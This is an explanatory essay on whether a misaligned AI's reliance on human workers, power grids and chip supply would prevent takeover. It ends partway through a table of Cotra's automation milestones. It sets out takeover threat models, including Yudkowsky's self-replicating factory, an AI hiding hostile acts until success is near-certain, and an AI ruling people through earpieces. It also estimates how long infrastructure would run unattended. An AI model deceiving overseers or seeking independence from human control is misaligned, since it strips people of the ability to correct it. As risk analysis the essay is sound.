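# Dependence on human labor and physical infrastructure as a brake on misaligned AI

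## The argument that AI needs people too much to turn on them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems cannot operate without people to mine metals, make chips, run power plants and repair data centers. Several writers have inferred that an AI with harmful goals could not act decisively against humanity, because destroying its workforce would cut off its own electricity and spare parts. This dependence would last until machines could do the same work, giving people time to notice the problem and fix it. If these writers are right, the dependence makes a catastrophe from a badly designed AI less likely, even if nobody learns how to design AI well.

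Most of these systems are large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, into repetitive mathematical structures, then adjust them by running a training process for months over trillions of words. The result is a file that is quick to copy, but a copy does nothing until a computer performs the arithmetic, and the largest models need many specialized chips for that. The chips sit in data centers, large buildings that need a lot of power and cooling and a staff to keep them running.

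Nobody can read a model's finished weights and work out how it will behave in every situation, which leaves room for misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, defines misalignment broadly as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. The debate about human labor concerns a narrower case, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such goals can come from rewarding the wrong thing. In one experiment that the report describes, feedback on answers made models better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without improving the models' accuracy. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the feedback is sound. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and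 when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

The worry about capable AI systems rests on instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable planner with the wrong goal has reason to acquire them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this with ordinary accidents such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up. Philosophers still dispute whether capable systems would seek power, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes many ways to resist the claim. Those who argue from AI's dependence on human labor accept the claim for the sake of argument and question how far such a system would get.

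### Extinction, takeover and disempowerment

"Catastrophe" covers several outcomes, and AI's need for workers does not protect equally against all of them. Extinction means every human dies. Takeover means one or more AI systems gain control over the world's future in a way people cannot reverse. Disempowerment means people lose control over their collective future, whether or not they survive. A takeover always disempowers people, but they can also lose control without one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gradual version in which people delegate one decision after another until they have no realistic way back, possibly while living in material prosperity.

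Claims that AI would cause human extinction need the most support, because people live across the globe in very different circumstances. Sienicki and Sienicki ask of any extinction scenario why intervention, adaptation and biological survival would all fail. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would cause extinction about 25 percent of the time, with an expected death toll of about half of the people now alive, though he calls the numbers rough and the subject speculative. On his estimate, about three in four takeovers would leave survivors, but they would no longer be in control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also allows that an irreversible loss of control could leave humanity completely marginalized without causing extinction. An argument showing only that an AI would not kill everyone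 therefore does not rule out takeovers in which people survive but lose control.

The question about dependence is also a conditional one. Write D for the event that somebody deploys a misaligned AI, i.e. puts it to use in the world, and C for a catastrophe which that AI causes. Since C cannot happen without D,

P(C) = P(D) × P(C | D),

where P(C | D) is the chance of catastrophe given that the misaligned AI is already in use. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the risk in much the same way, into the probability of deploying a misaligned system and the expected harm once it is out. Work on making AI share human goals aims mainly at P(D). The need for human labor bears on P(C | D). Suppose, with invented numbers, that P(D) is 50 percent and P(C | D) is 40 percent, for an overall risk of 20 percent. If the need for workers brought the second figure down to 10 percent, the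 overall risk would fall to 5 percent with no progress on alignment at all.

Carlsmith's own case for concern has this conditional form, with six steps that each assume the earlier ones: (1) it becomes feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) safe systems prove much harder to build than unsafe ones that are superficially attractive; (4) some deployed systems seek power and do great damage (he suggests more than a trillion dollars' worth); (5) this grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone; and (6) that outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. In 2021 he estimated the probability that all six would hold by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent. The argument from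 human labor challenges the fifth step most, because a rogue system might steal money or wreck a power grid and still be unable to gain lasting control.

### How the debate arose

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made an early version of the argument at Vox in 2014, partly in answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014), Lee argued that machines rely on people for energy, raw materials and repair, and would probably continue to. He thought robots able to maintain all the world's machines would be extremely complex and would need more robots to maintain them. Living things avoid this problem because they start from a cell that copies itself, but engineers had nothing comparable. He added that any plausible plan to take over the world would need the cooperation of thousands of people.

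In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the scenario that later critics had in mind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) An AI with internet access orders proteins by email and bribes or persuades an unwitting person to mix them. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, whose products copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air, spread through the atmosphere, and kill on a timer. Yudkowsky wrote that losing to such an AI would be at least as deadly as if everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". In another exchange, he described an AI that hides every hostile act while it raises its odds of success from 90 percent to 99 percent and beyond, so that people see nothing to react to.

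Heninger argues in an essay for AI Impacts that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI, because no one would be left to run the power stations. Yudkowsky's scenario accounts for this dependence. His AI first obtains a microscopic factory because that makes it "independent of human infrastructure". It needs only one person's help, briefly, and he has no idea what he is helping with. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether any such shortcut exists and how quickly an AI could find it.

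Lee returned to the subject in May 2023, a week after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, published in his newsletter, Understanding AI, contrasts two outlooks. "Singularism", a name he took from the technological singularity and from Bostrom's "singleton" (a single agent that controls the world), holds that a superintelligent AI could kill everyone if it had the goal of doing so, so safety depends entirely on giving it the right goals. "Physicalism", Lee's own view, holds that a rogue AI would at first control no labor, infrastructure or natural resources, so people can limit the danger by keeping control of the physical world. Lee held this view even though he found it entirely plausible that AI systems would come to design better AI systems and reach or pass human ability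 at mental work.

His main illustration was the physicist Leo Szilard, who realized in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb. The idea alone gave Szilard neither a bomb nor power. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it, and the Manhattan Project that followed took tens of thousands of workers and billions of dollars. When the first bombs were ready in 1945, President Truman decided how to use them.

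The example of Szilard is less one-sided than Lee makes it. Szilard lacked factories and workers, but a letter to the right person helped him get both. The bomb was built, though he could not keep control of it. An AI that persuaded a government to build something would lose control in the same way only if people controlled the finished product, which is doubtful for a weapon or a factory that runs on AI software. Szilard also wanted roughly what his government wanted, so his success doesn't show that an AI could raise comparable help for a purpose its helpers would reject. Lee thought it could not, because even if it tricked a few gullible people, it would still need accomplices who kept the secret from friends and family for months or years.

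The dispute revived after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Kraus objected in a review that intelligence is not the same as power, and that the book had not settled whether a misaligned AI would succeed. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a more specific milestone to watch for in *Self-sufficient AI*, the point at which AI systems and their machines could carry on without any living humans. An argument with Lee on Twitter led to a published conversation, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, in which Cotra thought AI would more likely than not reach this point within ten years, while Lee's median guess was fifty years.

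### The four premises

Both sides of that conversation agree that AI needs people now. To get from there to safety takes more, and the full argument has four premises:

1. AI needs continuing human work.
2. A misaligned AI cannot get that work against people's interests.
3. It cannot soon replace that work with machines.
4. People will use the time this gives them to find and correct the misaligned system.

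If all four are true, a misaligned AI cannot act decisively against humanity before people have corrected it. Lee's 2023 essay relies on all four. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, he wrote, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any AI connected to it. He also argued that an AI could not inspire the loyalty it would need from its accomplices. Because few if any robots could repair overhead power lines or replace failing servers, he expected a takeover to require several decades, which would give people plenty of time to change course.

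The conclusion depends on every premise. If the first is false, AI does not depend on people in any significant way. If the third is false, the dependence is real but short, and an AI that can wait will outlast it. The fourth is easy to overlook because it concerns people rather than machines, but a delay helps only if people use it to find and correct the problem. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that people would contain a series of worsening failures and respond with product recalls, new laws and international agreements. He also points out that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well long after deployment, for as long as open defiance risked detection. People could then go years without knowing there was anything to correct.

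An argument that needs four premises is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would hold only about 41 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Skeptics often raise this objection to long arguments for AI catastrophe, and it applies equally to long arguments that catastrophe is unlikely. Even if a premise is false, other obstacles could still stop the AI. Kraus mentions cheap language models that monitor more capable ones for signs of malice, and rival AI agents that would oppose any single system winning.

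The second premise can only mean that workers will withhold their labor once they understand what it is for, and that the AI can neither keep them from understanding nor make them work anyway. It cannot mean that workers will refuse any AI with bad goals, because AI systems already get all the human work they need from technicians and power engineers, who are paid for it and have no reason to refuse. A misaligned AI that nobody had identified would keep getting that work on the same terms. Carlsmith lists the means an AI might use to get people to work for it: payment, promises, persuasion and coercion.

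Even if one of these works, killing everyone would still be irrational for an AI that wants to keep running, because it would need people alive and working. It could still rule them, though. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it securely while people still did key physical tasks. Lee nearly concedes this. He told Cotra that an AI could run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, if those people were willing, but he hoped they would not put up with it. An AI in that position could also have its workers build the machines that would replace them. The third premise would then begin to fail as well, and the AI would begin to lose its reason for keeping people alive.

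## What AI needs from people, and how long it would run without them

The first premise, that AI needs continuing human work, is true today but vague, because a data center needs some of that work every day and some only when its chips wear out years from now. An AI that would stop within a day of losing its workers is in a much weaker position than one that could run for ten years on existing machines while looking for replacements.

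Cotra calls everything that makes AI and keeps it running the "AI production stack". Mines and refineries are at the bottom. Above them are the companies that build chip-making machines, the factories that use those machines, the servers that hold the finished chips, the networks that connect the servers, and the cooling and electricity that keep them running. If people stopped working, the layers would fail in roughly the reverse order, starting with electricity.

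### Electricity

A power grid stores very little energy, so power plants have to produce almost exactly as much as customers use at every moment. If they produce too little, the generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops. Automatic switches then disconnect equipment to protect it, which can leave the remaining plants with more load than they can carry. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas froze power plants while households turned up their heating. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes how the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, against a normal 60, before operators could disconnect enough customers.

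Dispatchers do this balancing from control rooms, and they are hard to replace at short notice. NERC (2020), the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, told regulators that the fundamental risk of the COVID-19 pandemic was a shortage of critical staff. PJM's *Best Practices for Control Centers to Limit the Spread of the Coronavirus*, guidance from a grid operator in the eastern United States, allowed infected dispatchers without symptoms to work in a "dirty" control room if a company had no other way to maintain minimum staffing.

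But a grid can apparently run for months with far fewer people on site than usual, as long as they are the right people. The power stayed on during the pandemic even though, according to NERC's *Pandemic Response* (2021), many companies sent most of their office staff home in mid-March 2020 and kept only essential workers in power plants and control centers. EPRI (2020), a research institute for electric utilities, found that these essential workers included maintenance workers, chemists, fuel handlers, engineers and managers, and that some plants isolated them to keep them healthy.

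The number of people needed to run a power plant depends on the type of plant. Since 1983, in a rule that followed the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required a minimum number of licensed operators on shift at all times. NRC instructions from the same era call for one senior operator in the control room whenever the reactor is not in cold shutdown, and at least two at the site. These are legal minimums for safety, and a reactor could run for a while with nobody there.

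Hydroelectric plants need less attention. The US Army Corps of Engineers has 75 of them, with 356 generators. In Hydro Leader's *Rehabilitating the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Hydropower Fleet*, an official says that each plant has a control-room operator, though some work remotely. Defense Media Network reports about 1,500 workers at these plants, or 20 per plant. Water Power Magazine's *Beyond automation* describes a study of unattended operation at another group of dams. The study found that the owner could cut a plant's operating staff from five people to two, or to none if maintenance workers learned the local tasks. Both options included a remote control center with ten operators.

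Companies plan for staff shortages and not for an empty control room, so estimates of how long a grid would run unattended are informal. The most detailed one comes from a power-plant specialist who was answering a newspaper column's reader about zombies, and who put the question to nuclear operators and pipeline experts. Una, in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, gives these figures for North America:

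| Type of plant | Likely time unattended | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours | Critical alarms every 1–3 hours, and fuel bunkers that run low |
| Natural gas | 1–3 days | Falling pressure in the pipelines |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | An alarm that requires an operator's response |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |

The coal figure mainly reflects the need for workers to move coal, not a shortage of it. Most plants keep their coal in an outdoor pile, and somebody has to push it onto a conveyor with a bulldozer. EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), from the US government's energy statistics agency, estimates that power plants held about four months' supply in August 2026.

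The grid would fail before most power plants did. Una guessed that scattered blackouts would begin within 4 to 6 hours, that much of the system would be unstable within 12, and that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants went down within a few hours even though their staff were at work. Operators isolated one area in western New York with nearly 6,000 megawatts of supply and used it days later to restart the rest. Una points out that there would have been no such area without the operators.

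Una's answer dates from a time when coal supplied 51 percent of US electricity, a share that has since fallen steeply, and nobody has tested it. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also expects fossil-fuel plants to shut down within 24 hours, but it too is an informal source. The true figure could easily be a few days. Even an error of that size would be unlikely to change which layer fails first, given the chip failure rates discussed below.

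A gradual loss of staff would leave more time. Una thought that with some warning, operators could cut off most customers, split the grid into islands and switch off non-critical alarms. Coal plants on low output might then last six months or more, and nuclear plants a year or more before they needed refueling. Splitting a grid mostly involves opening and closing switches, many of which respond to remote commands. An AI with access to the controls might therefore be able to do some of this itself, though it could not deliver coal to the plants.

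Backup generators would not help for long. According to National Geographic, they have a 40 percent failure rate, and most would probably stop within a day or two if nobody refilled the tanks and checked the oil. The article says a microgrid, a small local network with its own solar panels or wind turbines, batteries and automatic controls, could run unattended for weeks and possibly years. That estimate is for a microgrid serving a community, whereas a large AI data center can use as much power as a city.

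### Servers, networks and cooling

The best-known figures on hardware failure come from Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of that training, during which it stopped 466 times. Of those stops, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected stops, GPU memory 72, and network switches and cables 35. The system still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training, and software handled all but three of the stops without significant intervention by engineers.

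That last figure matters more for the first premise than the 419 does, because it means software already does most of the work of keeping thousands of unreliable machines running. But software can only work around a broken machine, which stays broken until a technician replaces the part. Without repairs, the supply of working machines shrinks.

Training also makes the hardware look more fragile than it is when running a finished model. All the chips in a training run have to work in step, so one failure can stop thousands of others. Each copy of a finished model needs only a small group of chips, so the other copies keep running if that group fails.

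A newer Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware again caused 78 percent of them. At 100,000 GPUs, Meta's researchers expect a failure every 18 minutes, and recovery took up to 10 minutes, so they developed a method that restarts only the affected group of chips while the others continue. This raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 percent.

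Engineers still needed between several hours and several days to trace 37 cases of faulty calculations, some of which produced no error message, to seven servers. This work is difficult, but a capable AI could probably learn to do it because it consists of comparing results and reading logs. Removing a faulty server, however, is physical work.

Companies also define failure differently, so their numbers are hard to compare. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a ByteDance system that detected more than 44,000 failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs but still did useful training 97 percent of the time.

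For whole systems, the equipment around the chips can matter more than the chips. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois, over 855 days. The average GPU server was available 99.5 percent of the time. Delta as a whole went down eight times, because of network trouble, file-system errors, maintenance and a tornado that disturbed the power supply. GPU errors caused none of these outages. One small fault, a memory error, went on for 17 days because no monitoring was in place to prompt a reset.

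Networks outside the data center need workers across a much wider area. Lee mentioned workers who climb telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. If those cables failed, an AI could still run inside a data center that had power, but it would lose contact with its copies and any machines it controlled elsewhere.

Cooling also depends on electricity. Nearly all the power a chip uses turns into heat, and if the pumps and fans stop, the chip has to shut down within minutes to avoid damage. In the Meta data from 2026, cooling accounted for only 2 of 678 interruptions, but technicians were maintaining the pumps and the water. It is much less certain how long a modern liquid-cooled data center would stay cool with power but no staff.

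Repairs often involve an outside company. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures in AI systems, cites an IBM report that hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5 percent a month and that many of the machines went back to the vendor. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that an outside supplier's servicing schedule was the main limit on repair time for a cluster of new AI chips. Even a data center with a full staff of its own would therefore lose capacity if the manufacturer's technicians stopped coming.

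### A data center that nobody touched

Microsoft's Project Natick is the closest thing to a direct test of running servers without people. In June 2018, the company lowered a steel cylinder about the size of a shipping container to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands. It held 864 servers in dry nitrogen and drew 240 kilowatts. Nobody touched the machines until Microsoft raised the cylinder in July 2020. *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*, from the trade publication DCD, gives a slightly different total of 855 servers and reports that 6 of them (0.7 percent) broke in just over 25 months, compared with 8 of 135 (5.9 percent) in a control group on land.

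Microsoft believed that the sealed servers did better because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and because nobody was there to bump into them. The company had planned for up to five years without maintenance, about the expected life of the computers. Ordinary servers can therefore run for two years without a technician, and technicians may do them some harm.

Natick is weaker evidence for AI hardware. Six failures and eight failures are small numbers, and its servers used less than 300 watts each on average. *Tracking Trillions* (George Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a Goldman Sachs analysis, assumes 3,000 watts for a single package of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Hotter, denser, liquid-cooled machines have more ways to fail. Natick also took its electricity from the Orkney grid, where people were at work throughout. Microsoft has since ended the project. Noelle Walsh, who runs its data centers,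 told DCD that it had worked, but when DCD asked about robots and data centers without staff, she replied that "we need people".

### How fast the chips would fail

Suppose that a fraction f of the chips fails each year and nobody repairs them. After one year the share still working is 1 − f, after two years it is (1 − f) × (1 − f), and after t years it is

S(t) = (1 − f)^t.

Estimates of f differ by a factor of almost a hundred. Natick's servers failed at about 0.3 percent a year. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand GPUs that had 58 incidents in a year of continuous operation. Only 8 incidents required a new part (five processors, two network cards and one GPU), or 6.25 for every 100 GPUs. The upper limit for Llama 3 is about 9 percent a year, which assumes that each of the 220 stops Meta blamed on faulty GPUs or their memory destroyed a chip. The real rate was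 probably lower, since some faulty chips work again after a reset.

The highest figure, 30 percent a year, comes from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. It is based on records from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before they failed. A 30 percent rate is almost certainly too high. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes a cleaned version of the same records and counts about 4,200 failures among 19,319 GPUs over nearly seven years, or 22 percent. At 30 percent a year, around nine in ten would have failed in that time. The 2.8-year average probably covers only the GPUs that failed. If every GPU had run for the whole period, the yearly failure rate would be about 3.5 percent, and it would be somewhat higher if many ran for less.

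| Basis for the estimate | Yearly failure rate f | Working after 5 years | Working after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Natick | 0.3% | 98% | 97% |
| Titan, from *SSH-Net* | 3.5% | 84% | 70% |
| *DumpsterCluster* | 6.25% | 72% | 52% |
| Llama 3, upper limit | 9% | 62% | 39% |
| *GATE* | 30% | 17% | 3% |

AI would lose electricity long before it ran out of working chips. One day after the last technician left, most of the grid would be down on Una's estimate, but 99.9 percent of the chips would still work, even at *GATE*'s pessimistic failure rate. If the grid lasted a month, 97 percent would still work. Losing half of them would take nearly two years at *GATE*'s rate and almost 11 years at the rate in *DumpsterCluster*.

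The formula overstates how long the hardware would last. It assumes a constant failure rate, although old equipment tends to fail faster, and it treats each chip separately, although one broken pump or network switch can idle a whole room of working chips. IBM's failure rate of 2 to 5 percent a month would compound to between 22 and 46 percent a year if nobody repaired anything, but it covers all kinds of hardware failure, not just dead chips. Even so, the chips would last far longer than a day, so an AI with its own solar panels, batteries and reliable cooling would have years rather than hours to find or salvage replacements.

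### Making new chips

Investors disagree about how long AI chips last. Lee and Greenbaum give a typical range of four to six years, compared with about 20 for a data center building and 25 or more for power equipment. National Law Review reports that the investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years is more realistic, while Nvidia defends four to six. Fortune (2026) carries a similar argument that chips last much less than the five or six years assumed in company accounts. According to The Dig, Amazon shortened its assumed life for some servers to five years in 2025, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own estimate to five and a half.

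Most of this dispute is about a chip's economic life, which ends when a newer chip does the same work so much more cheaply that the old one is not worth running, even if it works perfectly. An AI that could not get new chips would have nothing to switch to, so only physical wear would matter, and Burry's two to three years is the wrong figure. Heninger's estimate at AI Impacts, that GPUs last about five to seven years, is closer, though at most of the failure rates above, more than half would still be working at that age. Lee and Greenbaum note that people still rent Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips at prices that suggest a useful life of five or six years or more, although a general chip shortage may explain part of that.

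An AI would eventually need new chips to keep running, and it would need them much earlier to grow. Chip-making is the hardest layer to replace. Heninger points out that each step has only a few key companies, in different parts of the world, whose expertise others have found difficult to copy. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines for printing the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan, which employs tens of thousands of people, makes most of the leading AI chips. A factory that lost its machine supplier or its engineers could not easily replace them.

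Much of what the engineers know is tacit knowledge, skill that nobody has written down. Lee thought it quite possible that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details about particular machines, such as which settings prevent a certain problem, and a newcomer would have to rediscover them.

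Cotra replied that companies would by then have trained AI systems on this knowledge, because automating the work of a Taiwanese technician is profitable. Even without that training, she said, AI systems might become good enough at learning in general to pick up the job from textbooks and trial and error, though they would do it badly at first.

Lee doubted that the profits would be so large. He assumed that factories had already automated most routine tasks and kept people mainly to fix machines, so replacing them would save salaries without making the factory much faster. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, objected that a lack of trained workers already holds back attempts to build chip factories in the United States. Cotra added that TSMC was not expanding quickly enough for the demand she expected. Those are good reasons to think companies will try to replace the workers.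 They also support Lee's point about tacit knowledge, because TSMC could have trained enough Americans if the skills were easy to pass on.

Cotra's other reply is harder to assess. An AI that learns faster than any engineer might need far less than decades, but chip-making experiments take time and use up materials, and a mistake can ruin expensive equipment. Lee's estimate is a guess about humans starting from nothing, and an AI that had spent years helping to run the factories would have a head start. Both of Cotra's replies are about what AI will be able to do later, and she does not dispute that chip production would stop today if its workers disappeared.

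Losing the mines and processing plants that supply chip factories would take even longer to affect AI, because chips don't use up metal as they run. Fuel is the only raw material that existing data centers need right away. Making new chips, however, takes a steady supply of materials. Somebody has to mine quartz and turn it into silicon, and Lee observed that if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, a person has to be there to do whatever the machines cannot.

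AI also needs people to build new data centers and power plants. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that each megawatt of new data center capacity takes about 5 person-years of skilled labor and each megawatt of new generating capacity about 6. A one-gigawatt data center with its own power supply would thus take around 11,000 person-years. Training an apprentice takes four to five years, and master electricians learn some of what they know, such as how old wiring interacts with new digital controls, from other workers rather than textbooks. Goldman Sachs expects the United States to need about 760,000 more power and grid workers by 2030 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can't be vibe-coded away*). These figures are for expansion, and keeping existing equipment running takes far fewer people.

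### How many people AI needs now

Cotra guesses that sustaining the current population of AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Lee agreed, and he gave the same range for the number of people an AI would need if it ran a society through cameras and earpieces. Neither based the number on a calculation. Cotra said she would like somebody to map the whole stack, with the people, machines and power plants at each step, and track how the number of people changes. No such detailed count seems to exist.

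One obstacle to counting the people AI needs is deciding whom to include. Collier found it hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. A power plant operator clearly belongs in the count, but the plant also supplies homes and hospitals, and the operator needs food, roads and a doctor. The count might range from a few million people with a narrow boundary to most of the world's workforce with a wide one.

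The number of workers AI needs also depends on how much AI is running. Tens of millions of people support an industry that serves more than a billion users and is building new data centers as fast as it can. An AI that stopped serving customers and expanding, and only kept a few thousand chips running next to a hydroelectric dam, might need no more than a few dozen workers for years at a time.

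## What it would mean for AI not to need people

An AI that needs only a few dozen workers still depends on people, and Cotra's milestone is the point at which it would need none. In Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, plus the chips, factories, power plants and robots that sustain them, in which the systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely after "every human being suddenly dropped dead". "Indefinitely" here means until they hit hard physical limits, such as how many AI systems Earth could support.

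The definition doesn't depend on the AI's goals, so an AI that served people faithfully could meet it, and so could a misaligned one. The AI would also inherit whatever people had built before they died, so it wouldn't have to start from nothing.

Cotra wanted a milestone that people could not water down as easily as AGI, so hers requires that machines could keep making chips even after everyone had died. She told 80,000 Hours about a panel in New York in 2024, where the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven or eight panelists thought it more likely than not by 2030, yet eight out of ten expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked how these views fit together, they backed away from the moderator's definition and said that we more or less have AGI already.

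### Surviving, replacing parts and growing

To keep running without people, AI systems would have to constantly repair the infrastructure they depend on. With hardware like today's, they would need robots to maintain the power plants, cooling systems and buildings. Some of this work would be urgent, since most of the grid might fail within a day or so of losing its operators.

Repair uses up spare parts, and in the end the chips themselves wear out. Suppose that a fraction f of an AI's N chips fails each year, and that its factories add new chips equal to a fraction r of the stock. A year later it has

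N × (1 − f + r)

chips. The stock holds steady if r equals f and grows if r is larger. At the failure rate in *DumpsterCluster*, 6.25 percent a year, an AI with a million chips would need 62,500 new ones every year just to stay the same size.

Growth could begin without new hardware. Cotra suggests that the AI systems might at first make their code more efficient or distill themselves (train a smaller model to imitate a larger one), so that more copies fit on the same chips. If they doubled the number of copies per chip, they could lose half their chips and still have as many copies as before. Losing that many would take almost 11 years at the rate above. Cotra expects these efficiency gains to run out. After that, growth would require new chips, buildings and power sources, and everything needed to make them.

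To keep growing by many orders of magnitude, the AI systems would also have to find new materials when the old ones ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves from geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the Sun and can damage power grids. Cotra thinks this would take science well beyond what humans know. The hardware might eventually be microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours, much like those in Yudkowsky's scenario.

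She calls her threshold minimal because it does not require the AI to train more capable successors, though she expects that it would. The threshold is still demanding for a debate about takeover, because an AI that could replace its chips for a century but never invented anything would not meet it, even though it no longer needed people.

### Why it matters where the AI is already at work

More than a year before Cotra, Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed something similar as a working definition of AGI. *Vitalik*, ChainCatcher's news report on his post, describes a thought experiment in which all humans disappear and the AI moves into robot bodies. If it can then carry on civilization by itself, it is AGI. Buterin admitted that this would be very hard to measure, but he thought it captured the intuitive difference between a tool that always relies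 on human input and a self-sufficient form of life.

Buterin's definition assumes the AI is given robot bodies, while Cotra's requires that the robots, mines and factories already exist. An AI could therefore meet Buterin's definition while people still built and maintained every power plant. If those people died, it would have to produce working robots before it lost its electricity. Cotra thinks it might struggle, though she allows that it could find a creative solution. The definitions also differ in what the AI must sustain. A world of factories that made only more chips and robots would meet Cotra's, but it is unclear whether Buterin would call it a civilization.

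Cotra's definition thus combines what an AI can do with how widely people have deployed it, which she considers an advantage. Once AI can handle every part of its own production, she expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate, because it would be faster and cheaper. Anyone who doubts that disagrees with her about the future, not just about the meaning of a word. Including deployment also suits the argument from human labor, because an AI that could replace a technician in principle still needs that technician until a machine is in place to do the job.

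Planned Obsolescence puts the gap between the two at a couple of years at most. Cotra argues that the AI industry is keen on new technology and lightly regulated, that its companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and that they could take over the work of slower suppliers. Earlier AI systems would also have automated much of the stack by then, so companies could quickly put the newest ones into the same roles.

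These reasons apply better to AI developers and chip designers than to mines and electric utilities. Laws that require human workers would not necessarily preserve the dependence. Nuclear plants must by law keep licensed operators on shift, but a plant that machines could run would keep running if those operators died. Cost is a better reason for doubt. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee expected companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with cheap, specialized machines and hire a person for the rest. If he is right, people could keep essential jobs long after AI became able to do them, because replacing the last worker would cost more than it saved.

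### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, places AI's independence from people on a longer scale. She starts from how much output a sector would lose if people stopped working in it. That loss has always been 100 percent in every major sector. Modern farms have far more machinery than medieval ones, but without farmers the machines would stand idle and everyone would starve.

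Let B be a sector's output when people and AI work together, M the output of the machines alone, and P the output of people without modern AI. The three thresholds are then:

- Adequacy: M is greater than zero. Machines alone produce something, however little.
- Parity: M is greater than P. Losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: M is greater than B. Removing the people would raise output.

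The losses from removing people and from removing machines can add up to more than 100 percent, because each makes the other more productive. Cotra guesses that giving up farm machinery would cut harvests by well over 90 percent. The machines are still not adequate, because removing the farmers would cut harvests by 100 percent.

Parity is easy to misread for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sector produces 100 units with people and AI together, 30 with machines alone and 20 with people alone. It has passed parity because machines alone produce more than people alone, but losing the people would still cut its output by 70 percent. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt updates his forecasts after seeing AI do very large software engineering jobs. He puts parity at the point where firing every human in the field would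 be better than going back to the AI of 2020.

Supremacy already exists in chess. A person paired with a computer can draw against another computer by following their own computer's advice on every move, but then the person contributes nothing. Planned Obsolescence notes that anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would do better to use computers alone. Buterin similarly defines superintelligence as the stage at which people in the loop no longer add anything, and he also gives board games as the example.

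Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to the entire AI production stack, because she expects these two to set the pace for every other sector. The last column gives her timing for research as of April 2026.

| Threshold | AI research | AI production | Timing for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI agents alone make some progress | Machines alone make and run some AI hardware | Within a couple of years |
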